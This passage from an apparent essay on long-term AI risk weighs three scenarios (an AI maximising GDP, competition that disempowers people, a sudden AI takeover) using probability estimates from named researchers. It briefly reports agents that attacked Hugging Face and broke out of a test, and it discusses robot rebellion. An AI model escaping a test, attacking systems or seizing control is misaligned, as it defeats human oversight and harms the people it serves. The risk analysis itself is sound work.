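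None of these estimates fits the GDP scenario. Critch's 10 per cent excludes futures in which people live comfortably but have lost control, and the researchers' 5 per cent combines those futures with extinction. AI takeover accounts for less than half of Christiano's 46 per cent, and wars and other disasters make up the rest. All the estimates are at least three years old, and AI has improved greatly since.

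The same researchers gave 2116 as their median date for a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. But they expected machines to be able to do every individual task by 2047. The two milestones are nearly the same, so the gap of almost seventy years is another reason for caution. If the later date is right, the problem of an economy that doesn't need people won't arise until the next century.

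### Three different risks

*One AI that maximises GDP* is the least likely of the three. Somebody would have to choose output as the goal, give the AI power over a whole economy, set no limits and then fail to correct it. Researchers have taken only the first step, in simulations they can restart. Politicians have little reason to take the others, since they need contented voters, and a government that wants growth can get it without handing over control. A probability above 1 per cent for this century would be hard to justify. The Emirates show how a milder form could come about, with AI running much of a state that has promised to double its GDP, but that is far from an AI that maximises GDP.

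*Competition that leaves people behind* is much more likely, because nobody has to choose it. Its weaker form, relative disempowerment, seems more likely than not if machines ever do nearly all the work. Ownership is already very unequal, and only taxes or broad shareholding would stop it from becoming more so.

A permanent catastrophe requires much more. Machines have to replace nearly all workers. Owners and governments have to lose control or stop caring, and every attempt at reform has to fail. If the researchers' 5 to 10 per cent is roughly right, and the slow route accounts for a fifth of it, the chance of a catastrophe by that route is 1 to 2 per cent. The fifth is only a guess based on how evenly the specialists' opinions were divided in 2021. Somebody who agrees with Critch would put the chance well above 10 per cent, counting comfortable lock-in, while somebody who trusts Shulman's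 argument would put it below 1 per cent. The evidence of 2026 doesn't rule out either view.

*A sudden takeover* could come before either of them, because the slow route takes decades and capable AI would be running throughout. If the chance of a sudden takeover were 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of one within thirty years would be 14 per cent, and at 2 per cent a year it would be 45 per cent. The year's incidents are also more direct evidence about this risk than about the slow one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a test, but no economy has yet stopped serving its people because of AI.

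The two risks can also reinforce each other. Shulman thought it quite possible that a robot rebellion would involve software from several competing companies or countries. In that case, the race for output would cause the disaster, but people would experience it as an attack.
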